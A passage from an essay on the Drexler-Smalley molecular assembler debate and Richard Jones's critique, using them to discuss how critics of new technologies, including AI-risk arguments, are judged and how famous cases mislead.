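Smalley then changed his objection. He granted that something like an enzyme could place molecules precisely, but said that enzymes need water and that many useful materials can't be made in water. Drexler replied that his machines would not use water or enzymes. Smalley ended by accusing Drexler of living in a pretend world and frightening children.

By the four tests, the argument about fingers was weak because it attacked a design that Drexler hadn't proposed. Smalley's later objection was stronger. Drexler had calculations, but nobody had built anything that did the chemistry he needed, and Smalley was right to ask what that chemistry would be. He raised this question in two short letters and never pursued it in detail.

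Sociologists who studied the exchange doubt that its main purpose was to settle a question in chemistry. Sarah Kaplan and Joanna Radin, in *Bounding an emerging technology*, argue that Drexler and Smalley were each trying to control what counted as nanotechnology, and that the magazine recruited them to turn a complicated set of uncertainties into two opposed views. Granqvist and Laurila, in *Rage against Self-replicating Machines*, studied how people in the field drew the line between science and science fiction, and how popular movements outside science influenced it. If an exchange is partly about who belongs in a field, its apparent winner is poor evidence of whether a machine would work.

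Few of the people involved seem to have changed their minds. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* (2003), the inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote that Smalley's denials would backfire and predicted that molecular assembly would be helping to overcome poverty and disease by the 2020s. An essay in The New Atlantis called for the government to restore a feasibility study of molecular manufacturing to settle the question. In 2006, a National Research Council committee examined the subject and concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast or accurate such systems might become.

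### Jones's better objections

Richard Jones, a British physicist who works on soft materials such as polymers, made a much more detailed critique. In an essay of 2005 called "Six Challenges for Molecular Nanotechnology", he asked Drexler's supporters to solve particular problems:

- Small clusters of atoms often rearrange themselves, so a tiny gear might not keep the shape its designer drew.
- At ordinary temperatures everything on this scale shakes constantly, which makes it hard to keep parts precisely aligned.
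- Tiny parts have a great deal of surface for their size, so friction might waste much more energy than Drexler expected.
- The designs needed a motor, and nobody had specified one in enough detail to check.
- The machinery would have to work in perfectly clean surroundings and still take in raw materials from a dirty world.
- Nobody had a convincing plan for getting from existing laboratory methods to the first assembler.

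Jones pointed out that the molecular machines in living cells are floppy and make use of the shaking and stickiness that Drexler's rigid designs have to resist. He therefore thought engineers would do better to learn from biology. His objections concern things the designs depend on, would make assemblers less likely if correct, and rest on expert knowledge. Smalley could have known nearly everything needed to make them in 2001.

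A Nobel laureate can fail to refute an idea even when better objections are available at the time. Suppose a reader assumes that someone as distinguished as Smalley would have a 70 per cent chance of exposing a real flaw in the case for assemblers, and a 5 per cent chance of appearing to refute it if it were sound. Smalley's failure then multiplies the odds that assemblers are feasible by 3.2, and a reader who began at 50 per cent rises to 76 per cent. If a chemist writing for a magazine had only a 20 per cent chance of exposing a real flaw, the factor is 1.2 and the reader should rise only to 54 per cent.

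Nanotechnology and AI risk were connected subjects. Yudkowsky's 2008 takeover scenario relied on molecular factories, and Drexler later worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. People who followed both subjects had a vivid example of a famous scientist criticizing a different machine from the one proposed. That example may have made it easier for them to expect little from other famous critics. Searle then met that expectation in his review of *Superintelligence*, where he argued at length against the possibility of conscious malice in machines, although Bostrom's case didn't depend on it.

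The dispute about assemblers differs from the AI case because Smalley had a thorough technical book to criticize. He still argued against something else, so the lack of a clear statement can't be the whole reason critics of new technologies argue against the wrong claims. Chemists could also test Drexler's idea one reaction at a time. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham who had publicly argued with one of Drexler's supporters, received public funding in 2008 to try some of the proposed reactions on diamond. Critics of AI risk arguments had no equivalent experiment to run until much later.

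The dispute is still unsettled. Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler, which could be because the critics were right or because few people tried. Most of the money for nanotechnology went to more conventional work on materials.

### Why famous cases mislead

The disputes over Kelvin and Wegener are famous largely because the confident side turned out to be wrong. Most disputes in which critics fail are much duller. In 1931 a group of German-speaking writers published *A Hundred Authors Against Einstein*, and relativity kept passing its tests. Few people draw lessons about overconfidence from this dispute, because the physicists who ignored the book were right.

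Suppose critics failed to shake a confident group in 100 disputes, and the group was right in 90 of them. If writers retell one in thirty of the cases where the group was right and half of those where it was wrong, readers will hear of three cases where it was right and five where it was wrong. They will conclude that confident groups are wrong more than 60 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 10 per cent.

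People also choose among the famous cases. A sceptic can compare Yudkowsky to Kelvin, who trusted a chain of reasoning over the evidence of people who worked with the material, while a believer can compare him to Wegener, an outsider whom experts dismissed. Both comparisons are easy to make after the fact, but neither helps predict which one will fit.

The Kelvin case shows that a decisive and fairly simple flaw can survive thirty years of attention from able critics, but one case can't show how often this happens. To estimate that, a researcher would have to choose the disputes before finding out who was right, for example by taking every contested claim, including Kelvin's, that the British Association debated between 1860 and 1900.
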